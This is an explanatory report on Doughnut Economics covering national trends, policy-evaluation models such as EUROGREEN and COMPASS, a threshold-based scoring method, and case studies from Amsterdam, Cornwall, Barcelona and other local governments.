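Fanning and colleagues also extended each country's trends to 2050 and found that no country would reach the Doughnut. More than 100 of 147 countries would exceed their carbon share, and fewer than a third would meet the thresholds for life satisfaction, social support, democracy or equality. Fanning and colleagues stress that these extrapolations, from data that end in 2015, assume no radical change in policy. Readers can look up individual countries in Doughnut Economics Action Lab's *Exploring National Doughnuts* (2024).

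### Rich and poor countries

Fanning and Raworth grouped 193 countries by average income and compared each group's share of the world's shortfall and overshoot in 2017. They calculated a group's overshoot by multiplying its population by the amount its footprint per person exceeded an equal share. They used six ecological indicators and 21 social ones, and the table gives the medians.

| Group | Share of world population | Share of global overshoot | Share of global shortfall |
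|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 20% of countries | 15% | 44% | 2% |
| Middle 40% of countries | 43% | 52% | 33% |
| Poorest 40% of countries | 42% | 4% | 63% |

The richest countries' share of global overshoot is about three times their share of the world's population. The poorest countries cause almost none, so ending poverty there is a separate problem from reducing consumption elsewhere. The middle group is discussed less, but it causes slightly more than half of the overshoot on the typical indicator. Even if rich countries cut back to their equal shares, a large overshoot would remain.

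That conclusion depends on looking at one year. For carbon dioxide, Fanning and Raworth's method attributes about 50 per cent of the excess to wealthy countries, while earlier research that added up past emissions put the figure at roughly 90 per cent. The single-year figure is more useful for deciding where emissions have to fall now, and the cumulative one for deciding who should pay. Both use national averages, so they hide differences in consumption between rich and poor people within each country.

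### Water and other local problems

Water shortage, like fertiliser pollution, is mainly a local problem. Using less water in a wet country doesn't help a river in a dry one, so equal shares of a global limit are a poor way to measure shortage. O'Neill and colleagues divided a global limit of 4,000 cubic kilometres a year by the world's population, which gave each person 574 cubic metres. By this standard, 84 per cent of countries were within their limit. But a country can use less than 574 cubic metres per person and still drain a river in a dry summer, while a country with plenty of rain can use more without harm.

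O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this. They would have preferred limits for each river basin and month, but could find no such data that also tracked the water used to make imported goods, so they gave up local detail to account for trade. As a check, they looked at an estimate built up from the needs of individual river basins. Its global limit was much lower, at 2,800 cubic kilometres, but its figure for consumption was also lower, so humanity was using about 71 per cent of the limit instead of 65 per cent.

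That is reassuring about the global total, but particular rivers can still run low. Similarly, according to Smart Water Magazine, the European Environment Agency found that Europe as a whole is within its freshwater limit while some of its regions are short of water. A national Doughnut therefore needs local measurements of water, land use and fertiliser alongside its shares of the global limits.

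### Is it possible at all?

These results mean that a government can't simply copy another country. They are much weaker evidence that the goal is impossible, because few governments have tried to reach it and most have tried to raise GDP instead. Still, the failure of about 150 countries with very different histories and politics suggests that the goal is at least difficult.

O'Neill and colleagues estimated how difficult it would be to meet everyone's needs within ecological limits from the median resource use of the 20 countries closest to each social threshold. They concluded that everyone could probably have enough food, sanitation, electricity and an income above $1.90 a day without the world going far beyond those limits. The other goals, such as secondary education, life satisfaction and democracy, were associated with resource use two to six times the sustainable level.

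Rich countries tend to be democratic and to consume a lot, but this doesn't mean that democracy itself uses a lot of carbon. O'Neill and colleagues found only a weak statistical link between resource use and most of these less material goals, though the link with secondary education is strong. Hickel argues that countries could reach some of the goals with hardly any extra resources, for example by moving income from rich households to poor ones.

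Redistribution could also greatly reduce poverty. Fanning and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate that lifting everyone above $5.50 a day would have taken $3.1 trillion in 2015, less than 3 per cent of global income. But much of that money would have to cross borders. Hickel cites research finding that low-income countries could cover only about 37 per cent of their poverty gap from their own resources, even at the lower poverty line of $1.90 a day.

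Other researchers start from needs instead of countries. They list what a decent life requires, such as food, a home at a comfortable temperature, health care and transport, and then add up the energy and materials needed to provide these things efficiently. This links the Doughnut's two rings, which the Doughnut itself does not do, and Fanning and Raworth call such work highly complementary to theirs.

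Studies of what is possible give more hopeful results than the national comparisons. In *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), Joel Millward-Hopkins, Julia Steinberger and colleagues estimated that the world could provide decent living standards for everyone in 2050 with about as much energy as it used in the 1960s, despite having three times as many people. Schlesier, Schäfer and Desing reached the conclusion given in the title of their 2024 paper, *Measuring the Doughnut: a good life for all is possible within planetary boundaries*.

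The two kinds of study are compatible. The national comparisons describe what countries achieve with their current power stations, houses, farms and inequality, while Millward-Hopkins and colleagues assume very efficient technology almost everywhere and much lower consumption among the well-off. They show that a decent life for everyone needn't take much energy, but their scenario requires changes that no country has yet made.

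## How would a government use the Doughnut to choose policies?

A national Doughnut can show a government that too many of its people are badly housed and that the country emits too much carbon dioxide. It does not show whether to respond with a tax, a subsidy or a building programme, or what to do if building homes raises emissions. To choose a policy, a government also needs an estimate of how each option would affect every dimension, and a rule for cases where one dimension improves and another gets worse.

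The rule matters because no country is inside the Doughnut. For now, every realistic option leaves some thresholds unmet, so the instruction to meet every threshold doesn't help a minister choose between options.

### DEAL's guide for policymakers

Doughnut Economics Action Lab (DEAL), the Doughnut's own organisation, addresses the gap in *Doughnut Economics for Policymakers*, an online guide that Xiaoting Hou-Jones developed and DEAL last updated in May 2026. It begins by turning Raworth's seven ways of thinking into open questions, with examples of real policies. For instance, Hou-Jones asks officials who owns the main sources of wealth in their country and which existing policies increase inequality.

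In the more original part, Hou-Jones argues that a government's ability to build a fairer and greener economy depends on its internal rules and habits, which the guide calls its "deep design". The guide divides these into public finance, culture, operations and influence.

The advice on public finance is the most concrete. In *Fiscal Rules*, DEAL points out that most governments tie their spending limits to GDP. Under a rule that caps the yearly deficit at 3 per cent of GDP, a country with a GDP of €1,000 billion may borrow €30 billion a year. If its GDP shrinks by a tenth, it may borrow only €27 billion, even though its people need just as many hospitals. DEAL's alternatives include exempting green spending from the debt limit, guaranteeing a minimum amount of it, and letting an independent body set a target range that reflects social and ecological risks. *Budget Process* adds that governments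 should base budgets on wellbeing indicators and set aside money for prevention. *Procurement* recommends contracts that specify an outcome instead of a product.

The guide is less prescriptive about culture and operations. *Mindset* urges officials to move from controlling to learning, adjusting policies as results come in. *Assessment* suggests "future design", which uses role-play and group decision-making to bring the interests of future generations into a decision. Osaka University has collected 32 cases of its use. DEAL also warns against rigid metrics and static goals, which sits awkwardly with a diagram that has 35 indicators and a threshold for each. A government can reconcile the two by keeping the thresholds fixed and staying flexible about how to reach them, but officials may find that difficult if their minister checks the indicators every year.

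The guide gives fairly specific procedures but little information about what they achieve. Its page on fiscal rules lists five options without ranking them, costing them or estimating how far any of them would move a country towards the Doughnut. DEAL offers its examples as inspiration and doesn't select them very critically. The resources in *Participation* include a collection that presents grassroots governance in China as an example, although by the Doughnut's own measure everyone under an autocratic government is in shortfall. In DEAL's defence, countries differ so much that a single list of policies would be wrong for most of them. The guide offers useful ways to remove obstacles to a policy an official has already chosen, but it doesn't show how to choose between, for example, a carbon tax and a job guarantee.

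DEAL has started to look at software that might help. DEAL's *Can AI-based tools help evaluate policy impacts?* describes a November 2026 seminar at which Alan Fortuny Sicart, of the software company leonardo.impact, presented a tool called ORB. Its AI agents search the web for comparable projects in other cities, put the results on a common scale, and produce a range for the likely impact with a score for the quality of the evidence. This could work well for a bus lane or an insulation grant, though cities probably publicise their successes more than their failures. ORB is less useful for a country that wants to change its taxes, working week and power stations together, because few comparable cases exist.

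### Ecological macroeconomic models

For changes on that scale, economists use simulations. An ecological macroeconomic model represents a national economy together with its resource use, pollution and social conditions. The modellers take starting values from a real year and write equations for how firms hire and invest, how households earn and spend, and how much energy each industry uses. They then calculate the results one period at a time, often to 2050. They run the model with and without a policy to estimate the policy's effects.

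Many of these models are stock–flow consistent, meaning that every payment leaves one account and enters another, so a modeller can't fund a programme without accounting for where the money comes from. Many also contain an input–output table, which records what each industry buys from the others, so a plan to build homes also raises the modelled demand for cement and for the electricity used to make it.

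O'Neill (2020), in *Beyond green growth*, contrasts these models with conventional ones, which he says maximise a single goal, GDP growth. That is a little unfair, since many mainstream models maximise household welfare, but they do usually reduce it to one number. Ecological models allow several goals that can't substitute for one another, so they suit satisficing, which means meeting several thresholds at once instead of maximising one quantity.

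EUROGREEN is a well-known example. D'Alessandro, Cieplinski and colleagues (2020), in *Feasible Alternatives to Green Growth*, used it to simulate France from 2014 to 2050 with three packages of policies:

- **Green growth** combines renewable energy, wider use of electricity, incentives for innovation that saves energy and labour, and a carbon tax that also covers imports and reaches €188 a tonne in 2050.
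- **Policies for social equity** keeps the energy policies but drops the incentives for labour-saving technology. It adds a job guarantee that hires up to 300,000 people a year, and cuts the working week from 35 hours to 30 within five years.
- **Degrowth** adds a fall in consumption and exports, and a wealth tax.

| Result in 2050 | No new policy | Green growth | Social equity | Degrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
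| Greenhouse gas emissions (1990 = 100) | about 45 | about 23 | about 23 | 17.8 |
| Income inequality (Gini coefficient, %) | 34.3 | 35.2 | about 28 | 23.9 |
| Unemployment (%) | 11.4 | 13 | 2 | 7 |
| GDP growth (% a year) | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | −0.7 |
| Government deficit (% of GDP) | 0.7 | 1.5 | over 3 | over 3 |

The Gini coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has all of it. It began at 32.7, and unemployment began at around 10 per cent, so green growth made both worse. D'Alessandro and colleagues conclude that every package has a drawback. They also describe a "green growth paradox", in which the green growth package cuts emissions partly because it fails to produce growth, as unemployed people buy less.

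The design of the packages explains much of this. Green growth includes incentives to replace workers, but a government could adopt the carbon tax and the wind farms without those incentives. Degrowth cuts emissions most, but D'Alessandro and colleagues assume the fall in consumption, which they say is "certainly not a policy". O'Neill adds that the model doesn't test whether the technical progress in the green growth package is possible. Only degrowth met the study's target of an 80 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels. The European Union has since adopted a net-zero target, which none of the packages would reach without removing a lot of carbon dioxide from the air.

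The deficit figures illustrate DEAL's point about fiscal rules. Under degrowth, the deficit climbs steeply after 2040, mainly because GDP shrinks and not because the government overspends.

Philippe Lamberts, a Green member of the European Parliament, helped to start the modelling project in 2016, according to the team's blog post, also called *Feasible alternatives to green growth*. The model's political origins are a reason to compare its equations with other people's, though they don't make the equations wrong. Chong, Mazier and Reyes (2024), in *Macroeconomic policy evaluation in an SFC econometric model*, also used a stock–flow consistent model of France, and found that the investment needed for net zero would probably generate growth. *Macroeconomic effects of achieving Carbon Neutrality in France* uses a general equilibrium model, in which prices adjust until supply matches demand,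 and estimates that the official French plan would raise GDP by 3.4 per cent and employment by 2.8 per cent.

These studies simulate different policy packages, so they don't directly contradict EUROGREEN. But a French minister who asked whether climate policy creates jobs could get a yes or a no, depending on which modeller answered. Running each EUROGREEN scenario 500 times doesn't settle the question either, because the runs vary which technologies happen to emerge but keep the same theory of how the economy works.

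EUROGREEN's main results also cover only a small part of the Doughnut. *COMPASS* (Vogel, Van Eynde and colleagues, 2025), a newer, open-source model, covers much more. It links a stock–flow consistent model, which includes an input–output table, to a model of the population by age group. One module compares seven types of national resource use and pollution with planetary boundaries, and another compares 13 indicators of wellbeing with minimum standards. A government could use it to see which of these thresholds a policy package would meet.

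COMPASS still covers fewer indicators than the Doughnut, and its social half is probably harder to trust. Flows of money must balance, and burning a tonne of coal releases a known amount of carbon dioxide, but no fixed rule links a tax cut to people's satisfaction with their lives. A list of passes and failures also doesn't show which of two imperfect packages is better.

In *Modelling the Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare (ISEW)*, Dallinger, Van Eynde and colleagues (2026) have since added the ISEW to COMPASS as an overall measure. It subtracts the social and environmental costs of economic activity from the benefits. The ISEW can rank any two packages, but only because it lets a benefit in one area make up for a cost in another, which the Doughnut does not allow.

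### A score for the Doughnut

In *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning*, Vrizzi and O'Neill (2025) tried to keep a single score while respecting the thresholds. They tested it on a toy model with one environmental indicator, one social indicator and two levers, consumption and efficiency, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

The environment regrows and consumption depletes it:

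change in environment = 1.5 × environment × (1 − environment) − consumption

Below a critical level, regrowth stops. Social conditions improve with consumption multiplied by efficiency, and worsen when people need more than the environment can supply.

The regrowth term is largest when the environment is at 0.5, where it equals 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375. Consumption above this rate must eventually run the environment down, while very low consumption leaves people's needs unmet.

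Vrizzi and O'Neill give each indicator a margin, v, which is its average distance above or below its threshold over the whole simulation. A positive margin is a pass. They combine the margins using weights, w, that add up to one:

D = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + P × (w₁v₁⁺ + w₂v₂⁺)

Here v⁺ is the margin if it is positive and zero otherwise. If every margin is positive, P is 0 and D is an ordinary weighted average. If any margin is zero or negative, P is −1, which cancels the positive margins and leaves only the failures. (The paper's text puts P at 1 in this case, but the formula makes it −1, and only −1 gives the result that Vrizzi and O'Neill describe.)

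Take two invented countries, with equal weights of 0.5. Country A passes both tests, with an environmental margin of 0.10 and a social margin of 0.30:

D = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20

Country B has excellent social conditions, with a margin of 0.50, but misses the environmental threshold by 0.10:

D = (0.5 × −0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50) − (0.5 × 0.50) = 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05

An ordinary average would give both countries 0.20. The score separates them because B's schools and hospitals can't buy back its environmental failure.

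Vrizzi and O'Neill sampled 5,000 random settings of the two levers, and about 91 per cent fell outside the Doughnut. To find the remaining 9 per cent, they trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. One of its trees put the successful settings at efficiency above 0.488 and consumption between 0.192 and 0.381. That upper limit is very close to the 0.375 that the regrowth equation implies, so the method found roughly the right limit. It classified about 97 per cent of settings correctly, but labelling every setting "outside" would have been correct for about 91 per cent.

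The 91 per cent figure depends on the range of settings sampled in the toy model, so it doesn't give the odds of success for a real country. All the successes lie at low consumption, so if Vrizzi and O'Neill had sampled consumption only up to 0.5, about 82 per cent of the settings would have fallen outside the Doughnut. More importantly, a government can't set consumption or efficiency directly. It can set a tax or a building standard, but it has to guess how that will affect either of them.

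Vrizzi and O'Neill also trained a software agent to find a path into the Doughnut from a bad starting point by trial and error. In 30,000 attempts, it learned to avoid settings that they had marked as disastrous. A government has only one attempt, so it would have to practise in a model first, and the route it found would be only as reliable as that model. Vrizzi and O'Neill plan to apply these tools to COMPASS next.

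### Trade-offs that remain

Vrizzi and O'Neill admit that their score isn't fully consistent with strong sustainability. A country that fails one threshold can't get a positive score by doing well on the other, but the score allows trade-offs in all other cases. Suppose Country A's environmental margin falls from 0.10 to 0.01 while its social margin rises from 0.30 to 0.45. Its score rises from 0.20 to 0.23, even though it is now close to failing the environmental threshold. Among countries that fail, missing one threshold by 0.20 scores the same as missing both by 0.10. And since each margin is an average over time, good years can offset years of hunger.

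Other rules also have problems. A government could refuse any policy that makes a failing dimension worse, but then a poor country already over its nitrogen limit could never use more fertiliser to feed people. A government could work on the largest failure first, but in the world figures that is chemical pollution, and its figure is the least certain. Or it could count the thresholds it meets, but then it would score best by helping people just below a threshold and ignoring those far below it.

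EUROGREEN gives a more realistic example. The social equity package leaves 2 per cent of workers unemployed and narrowly misses the emissions target. Degrowth meets the target and has less inequality, but leaves 7 per cent unemployed. Someone who accepts the whole Doughnut could reasonably choose either.

In practice elected politicians would decide, and voters may not share the Doughnut's priorities. *The practical politics of doughnut economics and climate crisis* argues that people in rich countries judge policies largely by who deserves what rather than who needs what, which makes them resist both redistribution and the progressive taxes that could pay for cutting emissions. On that view, a better formula for scoring policies would not overcome the main obstacle, which is voters' resistance.

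### A housing programme, judged two ways

Policymakers in Britain and the United States already rely heavily on cost–benefit analysis to handle trade-offs (Sharpe, Mercure and colleagues, 2020, *Deciding how to decide*). Officials put a money value on each effect of a policy, give less weight to effects in the distant future, and subtract the costs from the benefits. The policy passes the test if the result is positive.

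In an invented country of 10 million people, 8 per cent are badly housed. Its carbon dioxide emissions per person are five times the 1.6-tonne share in O'Neill and colleagues' national study. Its government is considering building 10,000 homes for 25,000 of the badly housed. The table is based on all the construction happening in one year.

| Effect | Cost–benefit analysis | Doughnut |
|---|---|---|
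| 25,000 people get decent homes | +£2,400 million | Housing shortfall falls from 8 to 7.75% |
| Building costs | −£2,000 million | Not counted |
| 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, at £250 a tonne | −£125 million | Emissions rise from 5 to 5.03 times the country's share |
| Loss of wildlife habitat | −£75 million | Biodiversity gets slightly worse |
| Result | +£200 million, so build | One dimension improves and two get worse |

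The cost–benefit analysis gives an answer, but the £200 million total doesn't show who gains. Analysts often value a benefit by what people would pay for it, and rich people can pay more, so the same homes might score higher if the government sold them to rich buyers. The total also doesn't show that the country is already far over its carbon limit. The analysis treats the 500,000 tonnes of emissions as a cost that the programme's benefits easily exceed, and would assign them the same cost in a country well under its limit. Discounting also shrinks later damage. At 3.5 per cent a year, £100 of harm in 50 years' time counts as about £18 today.

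DEAL makes several of these criticisms in *Assessment*, and adds that such methods usually neglect effects on other countries and favour whatever is easy to price. An economist would reply that most of these problems come from using the method badly. Analysts can give extra weight to benefits for poor people, raise the price of carbon or use a lower discount rate. But the method doesn't let them treat some harms as unacceptable at any price, and this is the real difference between the two approaches.

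The Doughnut shows the breach of the carbon limit but not the £2 billion cost. The government might have rehoused twice as many people for the same money by renovating empty buildings, or saved more lives by funding clinics, and the Doughnut wouldn't show this. It also doesn't show how much each person gains. Moving a family out of a tent counts the same as moving one out of a flat that narrowly fails the standard. National percentages can also make a programme's benefits look negligible. Few ministers would fight for a quarter of a percentage point, even though it represents 25,000 people.

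A government that builds these homes accepts 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each person it rehouses, even if it refuses to put a price on carbon. With cost–benefit analysis, it at least has to write down how it weighs the emissions against the housing, so people can argue with it.

A government could combine the two methods by using the Doughnut to set limits and cost–benefit analysis to choose within them. Suppose it allowed this programme 250,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Building 10,000 new homes at 50 tonnes each would exceed the limit. Renovating 10,000 empty homes at 20 tonnes each would not, and officials could then compare the costs and benefits of different ways to renovate them. Ministers would still have to decide how much of the national carbon budget to give to housing rather than to farms, transport and other sectors.

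## What have cities and regions done with it?

Local governments have done most of the practical work with the Doughnut so far. Leonora Grcheva and Michele Vianello published the first overview of that work in October 2025, covering 50 local governments that had used the model since 2019. According to DEAL's *Doughnut in local governments*, they analysed 30 questionnaire responses and 91 policy documents and other reports. DEAL supported the study, and Grcheva leads DEAL's work with cities and regions. The study is a useful record of what these governments have tried, but the questionnaire went to the people in charge of the Doughnut work in each place, who were not the people most likely to criticise it.

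Grcheva and Vianello propose five main uses for the doughnut. They include measuring local conditions (Brussels and Barcelona), setting a direction for a whole place (Nanaimo in Canada and Ipoh in Malaysia), planning a single sector or project (Thimphu in Bhutan), and assessing the likely effects of a decision (Cornwall in England).

The main benefits were in how governments work. The Earthbound Report, a blog that reviewed the study, explains that the Doughnut helped departments cooperate, because each could see how its objectives fitted into the whole. The Doughnut also prompted governments to collect data on more than GDP. Only two of the 50 governments had dropped the idea at the end of a political term, though for most it is too early to tell whether it will last.

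Staff time is part of the difficulty. Cornwall's officials told the Local Government Association that training staff across every department takes time and commitment, that an independent review of each completed assessment can be slow, and that the work needs support from the top of the council (*Doughnut economics in council decision making*). In *Post-Growth, Degrowth, the Doughnut, and Circular Economy*, Savini (2024) writes that meetings in his own work with governments often get stuck on terminology, with each participant preferring the terms that suit their background, and never reach the question of how to cut emissions or inequality.

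The places in the study are also mostly rich, so local governments have tested the model least where social shortfall is greatest. Five are in Asia, and the only one in sub-Saharan Africa is Cocody, an upmarket part of Abidjan in Côte d'Ivoire. Portland and Philadelphia were among the first cities to try the Doughnut in 2019, but no other American city in the study has followed them.

A government can adopt the Doughnut as a goal, change how it makes decisions, change what it spends money on, and finally change how people live or how much they pollute. There is plenty of evidence that governments have done the first two, a little for the third and almost none for the fourth. The Earthbound Report concludes that the Doughnut "works", and it clearly appeals to officials, but a council can use it for years without building more homes or cutting carbon dioxide emissions as a result.

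What counts as adoption varies widely. In *Local Governments Case Studies* (2026), DEAL counts more than 60 local and regional governments and names 51. The list includes a statutory management plan for a Welsh national park and a village council budget in Kerala, but for Toronto it links only to a piece called "From Nanaimo bars to doughnuts". DEAL acknowledges that some of this work has led to lasting change and some hasn't.

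### Amsterdam's city portrait

On 8 April 2020, Amsterdam became the first city to formally adopt the Doughnut. Lisa DiCaprio writes for the Sierra Club that the city saw it as a guide to recovery from the coronavirus pandemic. DEAL had spent a year preparing a "city portrait" with the C40 network of cities, the consultancy Biomimicry 3.8 and Circle Economy, an Amsterdam organisation that promotes the reuse of materials (Circle Economy, *The Amsterdam City Doughnut*, 2020).

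A portrait asks four questions about a city:

| | Social | Ecological |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | What would it take for the city's people to thrive? | Could the city be as generous and resilient as the ecosystem it stands in, for example by storing carbon and preventing erosion? |
| **Global** | How does the city affect the wellbeing of people elsewhere? | What would it take for the city to respect the health of the whole planet? |

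The global row is included because a city can have clean air and decent wages while buying goods made with coal power by badly paid workers on another continent. Amsterdam did poorly on the global ecological question. Article 13's *The 2020 Framework for Environmental Sustainability and Social Justice in Cities* (2020) puts the city's pressure at 1.9 times the boundary for climate change, 1.8 times for fertiliser and 2.6 times for land use, with water use right at the boundary.

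The portrait doesn't rank problems or propose policies. Marieke van Doorninck, then a deputy mayor of Amsterdam, told The Guardian in 2020 that the model gave the city a way to look at its problems but not solutions to them. The P2P Foundation's *Amsterdam Is Pivoting to Doughnut Economics as Policy Framework* reproduces the interview.

### Amsterdam's targets and results

The policies came in a separate document, the city's strategy for a circular economy, in which materials stay in use instead of becoming waste. Circle Economy's *Amsterdam Circular Strategy 2020-2025* lists the strategy's main targets. From 2023 the city would apply circular criteria as standard when it bought construction work or offered land to developers. By 2025 half of all renovation and building maintenance in Amsterdam would follow circular principles. The city would halve its use of new raw materials by 2030 and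 become fully circular by 2050.

The Doughnut had little to do with the last two goals. The Dutch government had already set them for the whole country in 2016, according to *Toelichting haalbaarheid halveringsdoelstelling 2030* (2025) by PBL, the government's environmental assessment agency. Rotterdam has the same two goals, though it is not on DEAL's list. Amsterdam had also decided to become a circular city before it adopted the Doughnut.

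The City of Amsterdam's *Amsterdam Circular Monitor*, launched in 2022 to measure the city's progress, tracks the materials that enter the city, the waste that leaves homes and factories, and a set of social indicators. A later summary, openresearch.amsterdam's *The Circular Economy Monitor*, reports that material use is still rising, so the city would have to reverse the trend to meet its 2030 target. It also puts actual material use at 61 times the previous estimate. That figure is either a misprint or the result of a very different way of counting, so it doesn't show that consumption itself has jumped.

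Climate policy is doing better but is also behind. The consultancy CE Delft has assessed it every year since 2020. In its 2025 update, *Climate-Neutral Amsterdam*, it expects the city's greenhouse gas emissions in 2030 to be 46 per cent below their 1990 level, against a target of 60 per cent, which would leave them about a third higher than planned. According to the circular monitor, the emissions from what Amsterdammers consume exceed all the city's other emissions. A city council has little power to reduce those that come from factories abroad.

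Amsterdam's difficulties don't prove that the Doughnut failed, because the city may simply share them with the rest of the country. PBL considers it very unlikely that the Netherlands as a whole will halve its use of raw materials by 2030.

*Overcoming barriers for “strong” sustainable consumption policy* draws on interviews with people involved in Amsterdam's policymaking, held in 2020 and again in 2023. It found that the Doughnut had helped to get upper limits on consumption into the city's strategies, which is unusual because politicians rarely like to tell voters to buy less. But resistance kept the limits out of targets and measures. The city then shifted its emphasis to the social foundation, and the upper limits got less and less attention.

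When Amsterdam compromised on the policy, it kept the half of the model that most city governments would have pursued anyway.

Albers, Pugh and Brydges (2026), in *Implementing sustainability transitions at the city level*, studied Amsterdam in 2022 and 2023. They drew several positive lessons from people working on the strategy, but found that anything requiring a change of culture or a break with existing systems was hard to carry out. Janthe Albers is community manager of the Amsterdam Donut Coalition, a network of local groups that works with the city. The study's critical findings are easier to believe because she has good reason to want the project to succeed.

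There are a few, mostly small, signs that spending has changed. An interview in the Green European Journal describes the first "doughnut deal", which a resident of Amsterdam-Zuidoost started. People who had been shut out of the labour market make thick curtains for neighbours in poorly insulated homes, which lowers the neighbours' energy bills. The city has helped to pay for some such projects. The idea suits the Doughnut well because it serves both the social and ecological rings, though a council could fund the same work without using the Doughnut.

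### After three Amsterdam elections

Amsterdam's Doughnut has not yet been tested by a government that opposes it. A coalition of the green party GroenLinks, the Labour party PvdA, the liberal D66 and the Socialist Party took office in 2018, according to NL Times' *Higher taxes, greener Amsterdam in new coalition agreement* (2018). This coalition adopted the model, and the first three parties have governed the city ever since. GroenLinks and the PvdA now operate jointly as Progressief Nederland, which formed a new administration with D66 in June 2026.

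That administration is friendlier to growth than Raworth, who is agnostic about it. In *Geen economische groei maar brede welvaart als uitgangspunt* (2026), the councillors Bakker, Krom and Krijger of the Party for the Animals complain that the coalition agreement names economic growth as a policy goal several times. They quote a passage that welcomes growth "hand in hand" with sustainability and "broad prosperity", a Dutch term for wellbeing in a wide sense, and propose replacing it with a reference to ecological limits. The City of Amsterdam's spatial vision for 2050 (2026) takes a position similar to the coalition's, under a heading that translates roughly as "growth, gladly, but on conditions".

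Staff cuts may matter more than wording. The administration plans to cut 2,500 full-time-equivalent jobs by 2031, mainly in policy, management, communication, research and advice, as Pascoe (2026) reports in *Amsterdam council to slash jobs, focus on “providing a service”*. Staff in these kinds of jobs produce city portraits and monitors. The city and the coalition of local groups still work together, and in 2026 they described the relationship as "strong and fruitful" in DEAL's *Q&A Amsterdam Donut Coalition & Amsterdam Municipality*.

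### Cornwall's decision wheel

Cornwall Council, which governs a mostly rural county in south-west England, uses the Doughnut to assess individual decisions. An officer who proposes a project answers questions about its effects on 9 environmental and 13 social indicators (County Councils Network, 2020). Each indicator gets a positive or negative score, and a coloured wheel shows the scores in the report that councillors read before they decide. The council has assessed every cabinet decision this way since September 2019. One officer built the first version of the wheel in a spreadsheet in about three months.

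The wheel shows whether a proposal would make something better or worse but, unlike the Doughnut, not whether Cornwall is already past a limit. A bad score does not automatically stop a proposal, but it shows councillors where they might need more debate or a way to reduce the harm, and could in principle lead them to cancel the proposal.

The best evidence that the wheel changed a decision comes from Ashden's *Doughnut economics help Cornwall Council make climate decisions*, a case study written with Friends of the Earth. It covers Spaceport Cornwall, a site for launching satellites from Newquay Airport. The council knew the project would probably cause serious emissions, but not how large they would be. The wheel made emissions a formal part of the decision, so the University of Exeter estimated them, and the results led the spaceport's operator to invest heavily in energy efficiency at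 the airport.

If that account is right, the wheel changed how some money was spent. But the spaceport went ahead, and the council had already spotted the problem, so an ordinary environmental assessment might have led to the same study. Ashden also dates the episode to winter 2014, about five years before the wheel existed, which must be a mistake and casts doubt on the other details.

Evidence that procedures have changed is much stronger. Cornwall Council expects staff to use its decision wheel for most decisions (*Cornwall Development and Decision Wheel*), and it publishes the results, including wheels for budget cuts. For 2025/26 these cover proposals to reduce youth support services, end a service of sexual violence advisers, shorten recycling centres' opening hours and cut the environmental engagement budget. Residents can read what the council thought each cut would do, which is a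 gain in openness. It's much less clear whether any of the cuts became smaller as a result.

People who work with the wheel have said little on that point. In 2020 the council told UK100, a network of local leaders, that the wheel's impact was "forecast but not yet verified". According to the Local Government Association, the council called the wheel "extremely successful" after three years of use, but the evidence it gave was a new way of thinking and better cooperation between departments. In EDRC's *Realising co-benefits of climate action* (2025), a policy officer named three procedural advantages: staff consider a range of policy areas, different services work together to reduce harm, and the reasons for a decision are public.

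Officials in Flintshire, Wales, which has a similar assessment, have noticed the same gap. They want to see examples of good assessments and evidence that those assessments informed decisions, according to CAST's *Helping local authorities make decisions that benefit people and the planet* (2026).

### Barcelona, Nanaimo and Ipoh

Barcelona has used the Doughnut mainly to measure itself. The city committed to a portrait in 2022, and researchers then worked with over 50 officials, experts and other participants to choose more than 150 indicators. The University of Barcelona's *Putting Ecological Economics into Practice* reports that the city does reasonably well on health care and education, but exceeds ecological limits on greenhouse gases, materials and nitrogen. Access to green space is a local weakness.

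The researchers left out some indicators because no local data existed, and others because they were politically sensitive. The second reason is worrying in a monitoring exercise, because a city that helps choose its own indicators can avoid the ones that would embarrass it, and readers of the finished diagram won't know what is missing.

According to DEAL's *Downscaling the Doughnut*, the findings underpin the Citizens' Commitment for a More Sustainable Barcelona, which runs from 2024 to 2034. That is a step from measurement towards policy. Neither DEAL nor the researchers, who helped make the portrait, name a decision in Barcelona that the portrait changed. In its account of the survey, DEAL likewise mentions the Brussels region's measurements and visions but no changed decision.

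Nanaimo and Ipoh have made the most ambitious use of the Doughnut, as a guide to planning the whole city. Such a plan can shape where homes, roads and parks go for decades. This use is also the hardest to evaluate, because the plan slightly influences thousands of decisions and officials can usually find a goal in it to justify what they already wanted to build. DEAL has published interviews with practitioners from both cities, and in September 2026 it advertised a discussion of Ipoh's work, *What makes the Doughnut work in Southeast Asian governance and politics?* None of this material identifies a project that either city approved, rejected or redesigned because of the Doughnut.

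The clearest example of a changed decision comes from Tomelilla, a small municipality in southern Sweden that has built the Doughnut into its financial planning. It now plans to renovate an existing building instead of constructing a new ice rink, according to *‘It feels cool to be a cog in change’*, a press report. The Doughnut apparently favoured the option that used fewer materials, but renovation is often cheaper too, so a municipality short of money might have made the same choice anyway.

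### How could anyone tell whether it works?

Even if Amsterdam had met every one of its targets, it couldn't credit the Doughnut without some idea of what would have happened otherwise. For example, *Key facts and figures on Amsterdam's circular transition*, on the city's promotional site I amsterdam, notes that circular jobs make up 11 per cent of employment in the Amsterdam area, compared with 8.1 per cent nationally. But Amsterdam may have been ahead of the country long before 2020.

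A comparison city would help. Rotterdam is an obvious candidate, since it has the same national laws and the same circular goals but isn't on DEAL's list. Researchers could compare how much each city changed:

effect of the Doughnut = change in Amsterdam − change in Rotterdam

If household waste per person fell by 12 per cent in Amsterdam after 2020 and by 9 per cent in Rotterdam (both figures are invented), the estimated effect of the Doughnut would be 3 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The estimate is valid only if waste would have changed equally in both cities without the Doughnut, which researchers can partly check by comparing the cities' trends before 2020.

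In this case the assumption is doubtful. Rotterdam has a huge port and a lot of heavy industry. Amsterdam's voters chose a green-led government two years before the city adopted the Doughnut, and that government would probably have tried to cut waste anyway. In a simple comparison, the election's effects would look like effects of the Doughnut. But Circle Economy believes that Amsterdam's circular work influenced national policy. If it did, Rotterdam would have benefited too, and the difference between the cities would understate the effect of Amsterdam's work.

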